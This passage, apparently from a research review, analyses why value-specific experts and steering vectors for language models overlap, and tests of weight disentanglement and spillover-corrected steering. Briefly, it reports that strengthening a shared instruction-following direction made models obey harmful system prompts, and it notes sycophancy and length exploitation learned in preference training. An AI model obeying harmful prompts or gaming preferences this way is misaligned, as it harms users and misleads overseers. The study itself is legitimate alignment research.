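The failure may be due more to the text than to the values. The UltraFeedback models wrote answers of up to about 970 words, and almost all of them repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a limit on repetition, the length fell by more than half and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. HelpSteer scores barely changed. Honesty and helpfulness had looked incompatible at least partly because the answers were long and repetitive. The same reward model scored both versions, however, so an independent judge would have to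 confirm this.

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that developers should offer an adjustable trade-off only where objectives compete. They write that for correctness and helpfulness, "offering a dial would be a false choice". But a user who wants less of one without reducing the other would still need the control.

They also tested adapter merging on helpfulness and harmlessness, a pair with a real trade-off. They trained models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and averaged the two nearest adapters to reach the weights in between. The alternative was to use the nearest trained model unchanged. They compared both with a model trained directly at the target weight:

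| | Nearest trained model | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in helpfulness score | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Average gap in harmlessness score | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| Comparisons with no detectable difference | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Merging was clearly closer on harmlessness and about equally close on helpfulness, except at a weight of 0.9, where its helpfulness was far off. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little. The merged adapters came from neighbouring mixtures of the same two objectives, which is an easier case than merging one expert per value. The test measures how well merging produces intermediate trade-offs between the two values, so it doesn't show whether either can be changed without changing the other.

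### Conflict in content and co-occurrence

The case for dependent controls depends on distinguishing values that conflict in content from values that are only correlated, which can't be done from correlations alone. Two values conflict in content on a given prompt if no answer could satisfy both. They are only correlated, positively or negatively, if answers with other combinations of the values are possible but rare in the data. Only a conflict in content forces a control for one value to affect the other.

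Protecting minors and respecting their freedom to choose plausibly conflict in content when the question is whether to ban cosmetic surgery for minors, because a plain yes or no puts one value ahead of the other. Honesty and friendliness don't have to conflict in this way, because a person can give bad news truthfully and kindly. If a model becomes less friendly whenever its honesty coefficient rises, it has learned an association that the values don't require.

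Tsoi and Dönmez's correlation mostly measures co-occurrence. It compares answers to different prompts, so an easy prompt can raise both scores and a hard one can lower both, even if the objectives compete within each prompt. The conflict rate is a better measure of competition because it compares two answers to the same prompt, but it covers only the answers in the dataset. If one answer is helpful but unsafe and the other is safe but useless, the pair counts as a conflict, even though a third answer might be both helpful and safe.

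Conflict in content also depends on the prompt. Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue competing values at different times and in different settings, "but not in a single act". A model can likewise defend tradition when one user plans a religious wedding and encourage novelty when another plans a holiday. Both values could then rise on average across many prompts, so a response matrix built from averages would hide the conflict that occurs whenever one prompt calls for both.

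### Users with unusual combinations

Critics of dependent controls can accept links between values that conflict in content and still object to links based only on correlations, because a correlation in the data does not justify imposing it on everyone. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which about 20 per cent of European respondents gave high importance to both openness to change and self-transcendence. In some less developed countries, no respondents did. Controls based on the correlations in one of those countries would make it hard to select an outlook that is common in Europe. The correlations between neighbouring groups of values were also weaker in richer countries, so no single set of dependencies would suit everyone.

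A novelist may want a character who is devoted to family and hungry for power because the mixture is unusual. COUPLE's country profiles would rarely include this combination, and VALUEFLOW's results suggest that one trait would dominate in a prompted model.

A developer can easily link independent controls, for example with a preset that raises universalism by 0.77 whenever a user raises benevolence by 1, but undoing a link built into the value vectors is much harder. If raising either value by 1 also raises the other by 0.77, then raising benevolence by 1 while holding universalism still takes coefficients of about 2.46 on the benevolence vector and −1.89 on the universalism vector. Coefficients this large push the model far from the base, where linear predictions become unreliable. So even a developer who wants related values to move together by default has a reason to start with separate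 controls, except where one value is part of another or no answer could satisfy both.

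## Where the correlation comes from

How easily a developer can separate two values depends on why the experts trained for them came out alike. There are three likely causes. The same responses may score highly on several values in the preference data, training may give every expert the same tendencies regardless of which value it is trained for, and the base model may already represent the values together. All three causes can be present at once, but they need different remedies.

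### Overlapping ratings in the data

An answer with its facts wrong seldom helps anyone, so a dataset for correctness and a dataset for helpfulness will mostly prefer the same responses. Two datasets in which people rated answers from 0 to 4, *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024), show how strong this overlap can be:

| Correlation with helpfulness rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
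| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

At a correlation of 0.94, one rating accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in the other. A developer who trained a separate expert on each rating would end up with two nearly identical experts.

The correlations also depend on which answers people rate. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models and averaged 3.63 out of 4 for coherence, so coherence scores differed less between good and bad answers. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell, even though neither word had changed its meaning.

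The best evidence for UltraFeedback comes from Tsoi and Dönmez, who measured conflict rates of only 16 to 19 per cent between helpfulness and the other three values.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to the value vectors. At the base model, one preference pair moves the weights in the direction

(β/2) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

When two values rank a pair in opposite orders, y⁺ and y⁻ swap, which reverses the direction of the update. Suppose that both experts train on the same pairs, and that different pairs produce perpendicular updates of equal length. If the values conflict on a share c of the pairs, the cosine between the experts' vectors is 1 − 2c, which reaches zero only when they conflict on half of the pairs. The cosine would be 0.64 for helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback, where c is 0.18, and about 0.95 for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer, where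 c is 0.03.

VC-Soup comes close to testing this, because its filter pushes c towards zero. The higher cosines between its value vectors are good evidence that the data cause some of the correlation.

Reusing the same pairs can't fully explain the correlation, because Kim and Lee assigned each pair to a single value and still found an average gradient cosine of 0.51. Different pairs must therefore have something in common. The preferred response may usually be better on all four values, or it may just be longer.

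Some of the overlap may also come from the raters. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate attributes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found a version of this effect in a language model that rated business models. Adding a sentence saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business model shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. A model that rates chatbot answers could similarly rate a fluent answer as more honest than it is. Adding more AI raters might not help much, since *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.71 between AI judges on UltraFeedback.

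Human ratings have a similar problem. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that people's ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness are strongly related. But it averages each participant's ratings across conversations, so people who rate everything highly could produce part of that pattern. Safety was different, because rating a model as safe was only weakly related to choosing it for its safety.

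Datasets that record only an overall preference mix the attributes further. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4 per cent of the written reasons for a preference contained words about correctness, 49.5 per cent about coherence and 31.2 per cent about verbosity. These shares add up to 130 per cent, so some reasons must cover more than one attribute. Collecting separate feedback for each principle only partly solves this, since *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) did so and still found some fairly strong correlations.

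### Habits that every expert learns

Training can also change things that have little to do with the target value, and answer length is the best-known example. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies how DPO exploits length, and *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) cites a case where answers grew to 2.5 times their original length over repeated rounds of DPO. If longer answers are usually preferred in every dataset, every expert will learn to write longer answers, and their value vectors will share whatever weight change produces the extra text.

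Almost all of the models that Tsoi and Dönmez trained, not only those for UltraFeedback, wrote much longer answers than the reference model. All of those models were also trained on helpfulness, so the result doesn't establish that an expert trained on honesty alone would write longer answers.

Annotators may not notice such influences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9 per cent of the annotators' written reasons mentioned style and 1.4 per cent mentioned sycophancy. However, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* found that the preferred responses in its data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. If most preference data have this bias, that would help explain the sycophancy Arora and colleagues found.

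There is some evidence for a common direction inside the model as well. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites work by Raina and colleagues in which DPO changes the final activations h₀(x) for a prompt x to approximately

h₀(x) + α · d*

where α is a number and the direction d* is roughly the same for every example. This means that a single expert makes much the same change everywhere. It doesn't follow that the experts for honesty and helpfulness have the same d*.

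*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* is more useful here because it covers ten values. For each value, the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one, which left the effect of the prompt. The ten differences had an average cosine of 0.476, and their mean accounted for 48 to 68 per cent of their variance.

This common direction turned out to be about following instructions. When a prompt told the model not to hold a value, strengthening the direction suppressed that value. Strengthening it also made models obey system prompts that encouraged harmful answers, with attack success rates of up to 98 per cent. Part of what Kim and Lee's experts share could well be obedience to their similar system prompts. This is only a plausible guess, because the measurements were of activations, not trained weights.

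If habits were the only cause, every pair of values should have about the same cosine. For example, if half of each value vector's squared length came from habits and the rest had nothing in common, every cosine would be 0.5. Kim and Lee's cosines span at least 0.39 to 0.61, so habits probably don't explain everything. Studies of image models add little evidence. *Task Alignment* (2026) found that 20 task vectors were all about equally aligned with their average, but 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length would also be equally aligned with their average, each with a cosine of 0.22.

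A shared training history can produce a similar pattern by accident. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four domains in sequence and compared each checkpoint with the original model. Some cosines were high because each checkpoint contained all the earlier training. After the researchers isolated the change from each domain, no cosine exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

Value experts can have the same problem if they all start from an instruction-tuned model but the developer subtracts the weights of an earlier one. Suppose the weight change between those two models has length a, and each expert then adds a change of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and to the other experts' changes. The cosine between any two experts' weight differences is a²/(a² + 1), which is 0.8 for a = 2. Subtracting the instruction-tuned model's weights instead removes this correlation.

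### Values that the base model already mixes

Experts can also come out alike because the base model uses the same internal features for different values. For one training example, the gradient for a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the list of activations that enter the matrix and δ records how the loss depends on each output. The inner product of two such gradients is

(δ₁ · δ₂)(a₁ · a₂)

The cosine between the two weight updates is therefore the product of two cosines, one between the activations and one between the output signals. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, the updates have a cosine of 0.6. Two values that activate the same features and need similar changes to the output will produce similar updates, even if their ratings are perfectly separate.

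Cho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models mix kinds of "good" that people keep apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. In a second set, they kept the actions and added irrelevant objects with different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Models then rated the morality, grammar and economic value of the sentences:

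| | Grammar rating and human moral rating | Grammar rating and human grammar rating | Economic rating and human moral rating | Economic rating and real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

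Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings followed the morality of the action much more closely than the price of the object. On a scale from −10 to 10, it also rated the grammar of a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, while a sentence about paying for clean water got 9.29. But moral ratings stayed close to human ones and hardly changed with grammar or price.

The activations overlapped in a similar way. Cho and colleagues found a direction for each kind of good by subtracting the average activation for bad examples from the average for good ones, then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. Positions along the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in a later layer of the same model.

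To test whether the overlap affects behaviour, the researchers reversed each activation's component along the moral direction while the model rated the sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings also improved. Moral information had therefore been interfering with both judgements. But the intervention didn't produce three good judgements at once, because the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

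Cho and colleagues found this kind of overlap in pretrained models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so preference training isn't necessary for it. It had almost no relation to model size. They suspect it comes from the many meanings of "good" in ordinary text. They also checked whether the overlap was just an effect of unusual sentences. In a subset where the grammatical and ungrammatical versions were equally predictable to the model, moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40.

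Morality, grammar and price are much less alike than honesty and helpfulness, so these results don't measure the overlap between typical value experts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* offers a closer comparison because it studied Schwartz's ten values. For each value, it separated the part shared by prompted and unprompted expression from the parts that differed. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variance among the ten shared parts, and the values formed groups that roughly matched Schwartz's circle. The parts that differed had no such structure. The models were instruction-tuned, so the structure could come from earlier preference training, but it existed before anyone trained a separate expert for each value.

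Helpfulness and harmlessness may also rely on the same neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with DPO on seven preference datasets and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while those for reasoning and information extraction had much less in common with either. This suggests that the overlap doesn't come only from changes DPO makes on every dataset, since those should have made all the rankings similar.

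About 15,000 of the most important neurons appeared in both the harmlessness and the helpfulness models. If each set held 20,000 neurons, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1,100 in Llama 2. Chen and colleagues then ran the harmlessness model with the shared neurons set to their activations in the helpfulness model, and did the reverse with the helpfulness model:

| | Change in harmfulness score | Change in helpfulness score |
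|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, harmlessness model with helpfulness activations | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2, helpfulness model with harmlessness activations | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral, harmlessness model with helpfulness activations | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral, helpfulness model with harmlessness activations | −11.9 | −1.1 |

The same neurons affect both behaviours, but the two values require different activations from them, so sharing neurons doesn't imply a positive cosine. If helpfulness changes two neurons by (1, 1) and harmlessness changes the same two by (1, −1), the cosine is zero. If harmlessness changes them by (−1, −1) instead, the cosine is −1. Such differing changes to shared neurons could explain why the two experts in the Anthropic dialogues damaged each other's values, although those dialogues also contain many pairs in which the values conflict.

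### How to tell the causes apart

The following set of controlled comparisons could separate the causes. It is a proposal, although earlier studies have carried out parts of it for other purposes.

A developer would first train several experts on the same value with different random seeds to find out how high a cosine can be. That limit may be surprisingly low. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) trained image models on two tasks with three seeds. Across seeds, the weight changes for the same task had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.24, while their effects on how strongly the models matched images to text had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. If cosines between seeds were this low for values, a cosine of 0.12 between honesty and helpfulness would not be small. A standard correction for noise divides the observed cosine by √(rᵢrⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the cosines between seeds for the two values. If both are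 0.20, the corrected cosine is 0.6.

Experts for different values also need different seeds. One of an adapter's two thin matrices usually starts at zero and the other at random numbers, so early in training the weight change can use only the directions in the random matrix. Two experts with the same seed start with the same directions and will probably look more alike than their data justify. A few seeds may be enough, since *Model Stock* (2024) found that the angles between image models with different seeds varied very little. *Task Prompt Vectors* (2024) compared cosines across both seeds and tasks, but for trainable prompts instead of model weights. Two of its tasks looked similar until the researchers subtracted the starting prompts.

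Next, the developer would train experts for different values on the same prompts and responses, changing only the preference labels. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used a similar design for reinforcement learning, with runs that shared questions, prompts and answer options and differed only in the reward model. The developer could also train one expert with every label reversed. If v₊ is the ordinary value vector and v₋ is the reversed one, (v₊ + v₋)/2 contains what the model learned regardless of which response was preferred. A large average that is similar for every value would point to shared habits. Length needs a separate test, because reversing the labels also reverses any preference for longer answers.

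That test would use balanced pairs, in which one response is clearly more honest but both are equally helpful, long and fluent. In a related experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez kept the helpfulness pairs fixed and retrained the reward model for the second objective only on pairs where the two objectives disagreed. For instruction-following, this almost produced a trade-off with helpfulness. The conflicting and agreeing pairs also differed in number and content, so the result is only suggestive.

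Finally, the developer would repeat the training on base models that mix values to different degrees. The results of Cho and colleagues suggest that such models exist, since morality influenced grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 72B but hardly at all in Qwen3 32B. The three causes predict different results:

| Test | Overlapping ratings | Shared habits | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pairs on everything except the target value | Cosine falls to near zero | Cosine falls as far as length and style explain it | Cosine stays high |
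| Average the ordinary and reversed experts | Little remains | A similar remainder for every value | Little remains |
| Use a base model that mixes the values less | Little change | Little change | Cosine falls |

### What each cause means for the four views

Overlapping ratings support the view that developers should remove the correlation, but they should do so in the data, because a penalty on the weights, such as MVA's, leaves the ratings unchanged. Developers could collect more pairs in which the values disagree, which is the opposite of what VC-Soup does. But if an answer has to be correct to be helpful, such pairs will be rare and odd, and the view that related values should move together is more convincing.

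Shared habits are a reason to keep the common part separate. A habit of writing long answers belongs to no value, so a developer can remove it from every expert or give it its own control. This would also prevent a merge from adding the habit several times. MVA's penalty works less well here because it would leave the habit in the first expert.

If the base model mixes the values, better ratings won't be enough, because balanced data would still train the same internal features. Developers could try to change those features, but the experiment by Cho and colleagues suggests that this can damage moral judgement. They could also accept the overlap and search for coefficients that give a good compromise, as defenders of plain merging recommend. Whether they should accept it depends on the values. A link between benevolence and universalism makes sense to most people, but few would want a model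 to lower its estimate of a watch's value because the owner did something immoral.

The only remedy needed for correlation from a common seed or the wrong starting model is a better measurement. Such correlation is not evidence about the values, and changing the experts to remove it could weaken them for no benefit.

Overlapping ratings are the best-supported explanation for the correlation, at least for close pairs such as correctness and helpfulness. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflicts in the data and the shared neurons probably both contribute, so better data alone may not produce two independent controls.

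## Does separating the weights separate the behaviour?

If two value vectors overlap, a developer can train perpendicular ones instead or choose merge coefficients that cancel the overlap. Research on image classifiers helps explain when such changes to the weights change behaviour as intended. A 2026 study tested the cancelling method on a language model's activations.

### Weight disentanglement

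Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the ideal result of a merge and named it *weight disentanglement*. Their experts are for tasks, and each task i has its own set of inputs Dᵢ, such as photographs of cars or handwritten digits. No input belongs to two tasks. Disentanglement means that, over some range of coefficients,

f(x; θ₀ + c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + cᵢvᵢ) for every x in Dᵢ

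where f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x with weights θ. Inputs that belong to no task must get the base model's output. The vector for cars thus changes answers about cars and nothing else.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how well a model separates behaviour by merging two experts and counting how often the merged model's predictions differ from those of the model with only the relevant expert. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the predictions rarely differed near the base model, but they differed more often when both experts' coefficients exceeded 1.

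The definition doesn't fit values as it stands, because honesty and helpfulness apply to the same prompts. If D₁ and D₂ were the same set, the merged output would have to equal both f(x; θ₀ + c₁v₁) and f(x; θ₀ + c₂v₂). Setting c₂ to zero shows that the honesty vector could then have no effect at all. A version for values has to compare scores instead of whole outputs. If Bᵢ is the score for behaviour i, it requires

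Bᵢ(θ₀ + c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ) = Bᵢ(θ₀ + cᵢvᵢ)

Every off-diagonal entry of the response matrix must then be zero at every setting, not only near the base model. This is harder than separating cars from digits, where the input shows which task applies.

A small weight change usually has a roughly linear effect, which might seem enough to explain why merging works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation, f(x; θ₀) + v · ∇f(x; θ₀), in which the effects of several vectors add up exactly. They added eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model they used:

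| | Average accuracy of the merged model (%) | Share of the separate experts' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary model | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary training, linear approximation | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Training in the linear approximation | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Both linear versions kept more of the experts' accuracy, so linearity does reduce interference, but it doesn't guarantee separation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linear version of a randomly initialised model, the experts averaged 27.8 per cent accuracy and the merged model only 3.8 per cent, below the untrained network's 5.3 per cent. They conclude that models acquire disentanglement during pre-training. Linearity isn't enough because it only means that effects add up, and separation also requires some of those effects to be zero. In the honesty and helpfulness example, which is perfectly linear, raising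 honesty still moves helpfulness 60 per cent as far.

### Enforcing perpendicular weights

At the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, proposed an explanation for how disentanglement arises. Under the linear approximation, the vector for task j leaves task i alone exactly when

vⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in Dᵢ

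This is the response-matrix entry gᵢ · vⱼ from the first section, computed separately for each input. One task's vector has to be perpendicular to the other task's gradients, not to the other task's vector.

Liu, Yin and colleagues explain disentanglement by proposing that a good base model uses different internal features for different tasks. If car recognition uses one set of features and digit recognition another, training on digits hardly changes the features for cars. They prove that this specialisation produces both disentanglement and perpendicular columns in the model's weight matrices, and they say the columns shouldn't count as a direct cause of disentanglement.

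The weight columns in a pretrained CLIP model are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because random columns with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too. The supplement to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* analyses this using probability. If specialisation always produces perpendicular columns, finding them divides the prior probability of specialisation by the share of models that have such columns. For example, if 10 per cent of models are specialised and 90 per cent have perpendicular columns, the finding raises the probability of specialisation from 10 to about 11 per cent.

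The assumption of specialisation also fits values poorly, since Chen and colleagues found thousands of neurons that matter for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that shared features break their guarantee. Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a training penalty that pushes the columns of each expert's weight change closer to perpendicular to one another. They report consistent improvements for several merging methods.

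The OrthoReg penalty applies within one expert, however, so it cannot by itself separate the weights of two experts. Two identical experts could each have perpendicular columns and still have a cosine of 1 with each other. The method must also rely on the tasks being different, which is doubtful for honesty and helpfulness.

Direct tests of perpendicular adapters give mixed results. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), which tested merging on image tasks, reports that average accuracy fell significantly when the adapters became less perpendicular. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, combined adapters for concepts such as an object and a style. Their method kept the adapters' outputs strictly perpendicular, but the concepts still did not separate. Making adapters perpendicular may reduce interference between tasks without making each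 adapter control only one concept. That would improve average accuracy but wouldn't help a user who wants to change the style and keep the object.

Two adapters can even be nearly perpendicular after learning the same thing. *Mostly Reading* (2026) considers two adapters that receive identical gradients but start from different random matrices. Their expected cosine is about r/d, where r is the adapter's rank and d is the number of inputs to the layer. For a rank of 16 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.004. The measured average across 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on documents was 0.0066, nearly four times the reference value for those adapters. A cosine this small can be a sign of shared learning, so MVA's near-zero cosines are weak evidence of separate behaviour.

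The effect of a weight change also depends on the input. Suppose an honesty expert adds caveats to answers to factual questions, and a helpfulness expert adds the same caveats to advice. Their weight changes are u·aᵀ and u·bᵀ, where a and b are the activations for the two kinds of prompt and u is the output that produces caveats. If a and b are perpendicular, so are the weight changes. But a factual question about which medicine to take produces both activations, so the two changes add together and the user gets twice the caveats.

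Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMerge-OPD*, found a similar problem in merged robot controllers. One expert closed a door, which required walking, and another bent down to pick something up, which required standing still. On inputs for the bending task, the median cosine between the experts' responses was −0.73. The merged robot tried to walk when it should have stood still, and failed all ten attempts. Training the experts with a penalty on their responses raised the cosine to −0.31, and the merged robot succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few trials, the improvement could be due to chance. The penalty also spread each response over more directions, which could explain the improvement instead of the smaller conflict.

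### Cancelling the overlap with coefficients

Instead of retraining the experts, a developer can choose coefficients that cancel the overlap. To raise honesty by 0.5 without changing helpfulness in the running example, where the cosine is 0.6, the coefficients must satisfy

c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 0.5

0.6c₁ + c₂ = 0

The solution is about +0.78 for honesty and −0.47 for helpfulness. In general, the developer multiplies the list of desired changes by the inverse of the Gram matrix. This corrects both controls, whereas MVA's sequential training corrected only one.

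The cost is a larger weight change. Raising honesty alone by 0.5 moves the weights by 0.5, while the corrected version moves them by 0.625. For a cosine of ρ, the distance grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²):

| Cosine | Honesty coefficient | Helpfulness coefficient | Length of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | −2.37 | 1.15 |

Kim and Lee's bound on the error of the linear prediction is 1.6 times as large at a cosine of 0.6 as for perpendicular vectors, and 5.3 times as large at 0.9. The coefficients at 0.9 also lie well outside the range in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found little interference. Adding more values makes the weights move further. With four values whose pairwise cosines are all 0.6, the same change in honesty moves the weights by 0.70.

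Large opposing coefficients also magnify measurement errors. Suppose a developer uses a cosine of 0.9 when the true off-target effect is 0.85 for both controls. The corrected setting then lowers helpfulness by 0.13, about a quarter of the intended change in honesty. If the cosine is 0.6 and the true effect is 0.55, helpfulness falls by only 0.04.

### The same correction on activations

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to *activation steering*, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, and 200 climate questions from the Stack Exchange forums. The four values were accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations.

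The main method finds a direction for each value by comparing the model's activations under a prompt that gives it a persona devoted to the value with its activations under a neutral prompt. The average difference over 1,255 questions is the *contrast direction*. The cosines between these directions were between 0.54 and 0.87. Two alternatives use the same kind of comparison. ActAdd takes a single pair of prompts, and RepE takes the main direction of variation across many pairs. A fourth method trains a classifier, or *probe*, to detect whether a question involves the value. The probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.21.

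For every question, the researchers steered towards one value and compared the answer with an unsteered one. DeepSeek-Chat judged which answer put more emphasis on each of the four values. The "three judges" in the study are three calls to this one model, with the answers in random order and a majority vote. The *net steering effect* is the steered answer's score on the target value minus its average score on the other three:

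| Directions | Target value (%) | Other values (%) | Net steering effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, uncorrected | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Contrast, corrected | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| RepE, uncorrected | 53.3 | 49.6 | 3.7 |
| RepE, corrected | 57.5 | 49.5 | 7.8 |
| ActAdd, uncorrected | 52.1 | 48.2 | 3.2 |
| ActAdd, corrected | 53.4 | 46.9 | 6.4 |
| Probe, uncorrected | 55.5 | 49.7 | 5.8 |
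| Different layer for each value | 50.6 | 49.1 | 1.5 |

Some net effects differ from the gap between the two columns, by up to 0.7 points for uncorrected ActAdd. The improvement for contrast directions is statistically significant but modest, given that the correction separates the directions exactly. A plain instruction to emphasise the target value did about as well, with a net effect of 16.9 points.

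### Suppression or independence

Before the correction, the score for the other values was 49.4 per cent, close to the neutral 50, so on average there was hardly any spillover to remove. The correction lowered this score by 6.5 points and raised the target score by only 1.6, so about four-fifths of the gain came from less emphasis on the other values. If the controls were independent, the score for the other values would have stayed near 50 per cent.

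Ties make these scores harder to interpret because each counts as half a win, and 49.5 per cent of all verdicts in the main experiment were ties. A score of 50 per cent can mean that every comparison was a tie, or that many wins and losses cancelled out. If half of the verdicts behind the 42.9 per cent score were ties, the steered answer won 18 per cent of the comparisons on the other values and lost 32 per cent, a clear shift against those values.

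The averages also hide large differences between target values. For contrast directions, counting each vote separately gives:

| Target value | Target, before and after correction (%) | Other values, before and after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.9 → 64.8 | 50.7 → 49.7 |
| Technology and economics | 51.9 → 53.1 | 49.9 → 40.1 |
| Social justice | 52.7 → 59.4 | 47.1 → 37.7 |
| Future generations | 55.0 → 50.9 | 49.2 → 46.3 |

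Accuracy behaves much like an independent control, but steering towards social justice moves the other values further from neutral than it moves social justice. The correction removes most of the intended effect of steering towards the value of future generations.

Some loss of emphasis may be unavoidable, because a short answer that says more about social justice has less room for economics. But persona prompts caused much less of it in a test on 20 questions, raising the target value by 2.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowering the others by 0.3 on average. Any steering might also make answers focus less on values, which would put the true neutral point below 50. Steering in a random direction could test this, but the main comparison of nine methods did not include it.

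In the human ratings, the gain from the correction was in the target values, whereas in the model's verdicts most of it was in the other values. For target values, human raters chose the steered answer in 33 per cent of comparisons with the correction and 15 per cent without it. For the other values, the rates were 14 and 12 per cent. However, ties are counted like losses in the human figures, so a shift from ties to losses on the other values would not show. There were also fewer than 50 target comparisons for each method.

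The best evidence that the correction removes real spillover comes from a smaller test of steering strength, with 20 questions. At the highest strength, uncorrected contrast directions scored 74.4 per cent on the target value and 62.7 per cent on the other values. With the correction, the scores were 80.0 and 47.3 per cent, close to what the theory predicts. But at the strength used in the main experiment, the other values scored about 63 per cent with or without the correction.

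Results on other models also cast doubt on the geometric explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the net effect from 2.5 to 7.2 points, but the score for the other values went from 57.1 to 57.8 per cent. The spillover remained, so the gain came from a stronger effect on the target value. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected contrast directions reached a net effect of only about 4 points.

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four values from medical ethics, whose directions overlapped much less. If overlap were the main problem, the correction should have helped less there, but the gain was 11.7 points, compared with 8.1 for climate. Evidence, whose direction was closest to perpendicular to the others, gained the most. With only 50 questions, this could partly be noise. Otherwise, the correction must be doing more than removing overlap.

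The correction also worked poorly when a request combined two similar values. For social justice and future generations, whose directions had a cosine of 0.87, steering reached a net effect of 15.5 points without the correction and only 3.5 with it. Much of the inverse's adjustment separates the two directions, even though the user wants to raise both values.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

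The probe directions show that perpendicular directions don't guarantee better control. Without correction, they had a net steering effect of 5.8 points, almost the same as the heavily overlapping contrast directions. Pan and colleagues describe probe directions as "causally inert". That description fits the 8-billion-weight Llama model, where the net effect was 0.1 points, better than it fits the smaller model.

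Probe and contrast directions for the same value had cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 on the larger model. A probe direction captures whatever best distinguishes questions that involve social justice from those that don't, which might be just a phrase like "low-income community". A contrast direction captures what changes inside the model when it answers as an advocate for social justice. That change includes the opinionated manner of advocates in general, and Pan and colleagues attribute most of the overlap between contrast directions to it.

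The probes controlled values more independently on the smaller model than their net steering effect suggests. They raised the target value 5.5 points above neutral and left the others 0.3 points below it, whereas corrected contrast directions raised the target by 6.8 points and lowered the others by 7.1. The net effect is higher for the contrast directions because a fall in the other values adds to it. Corrected RepE directions had better averages still, with the target at 57.5 per cent and the others at 49.5, but the average for the others combines errors in opposite directions. The other values were at about 43 per cent when the target was technology and economics, and at 54 per cent when it was social justice.

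Value vectors probably resemble contrast directions more than probes, since experts learn to write answers, not just to classify questions. A developer who uses a probe to look for perpendicular directions may therefore find some that identify a value well but do little to control it.

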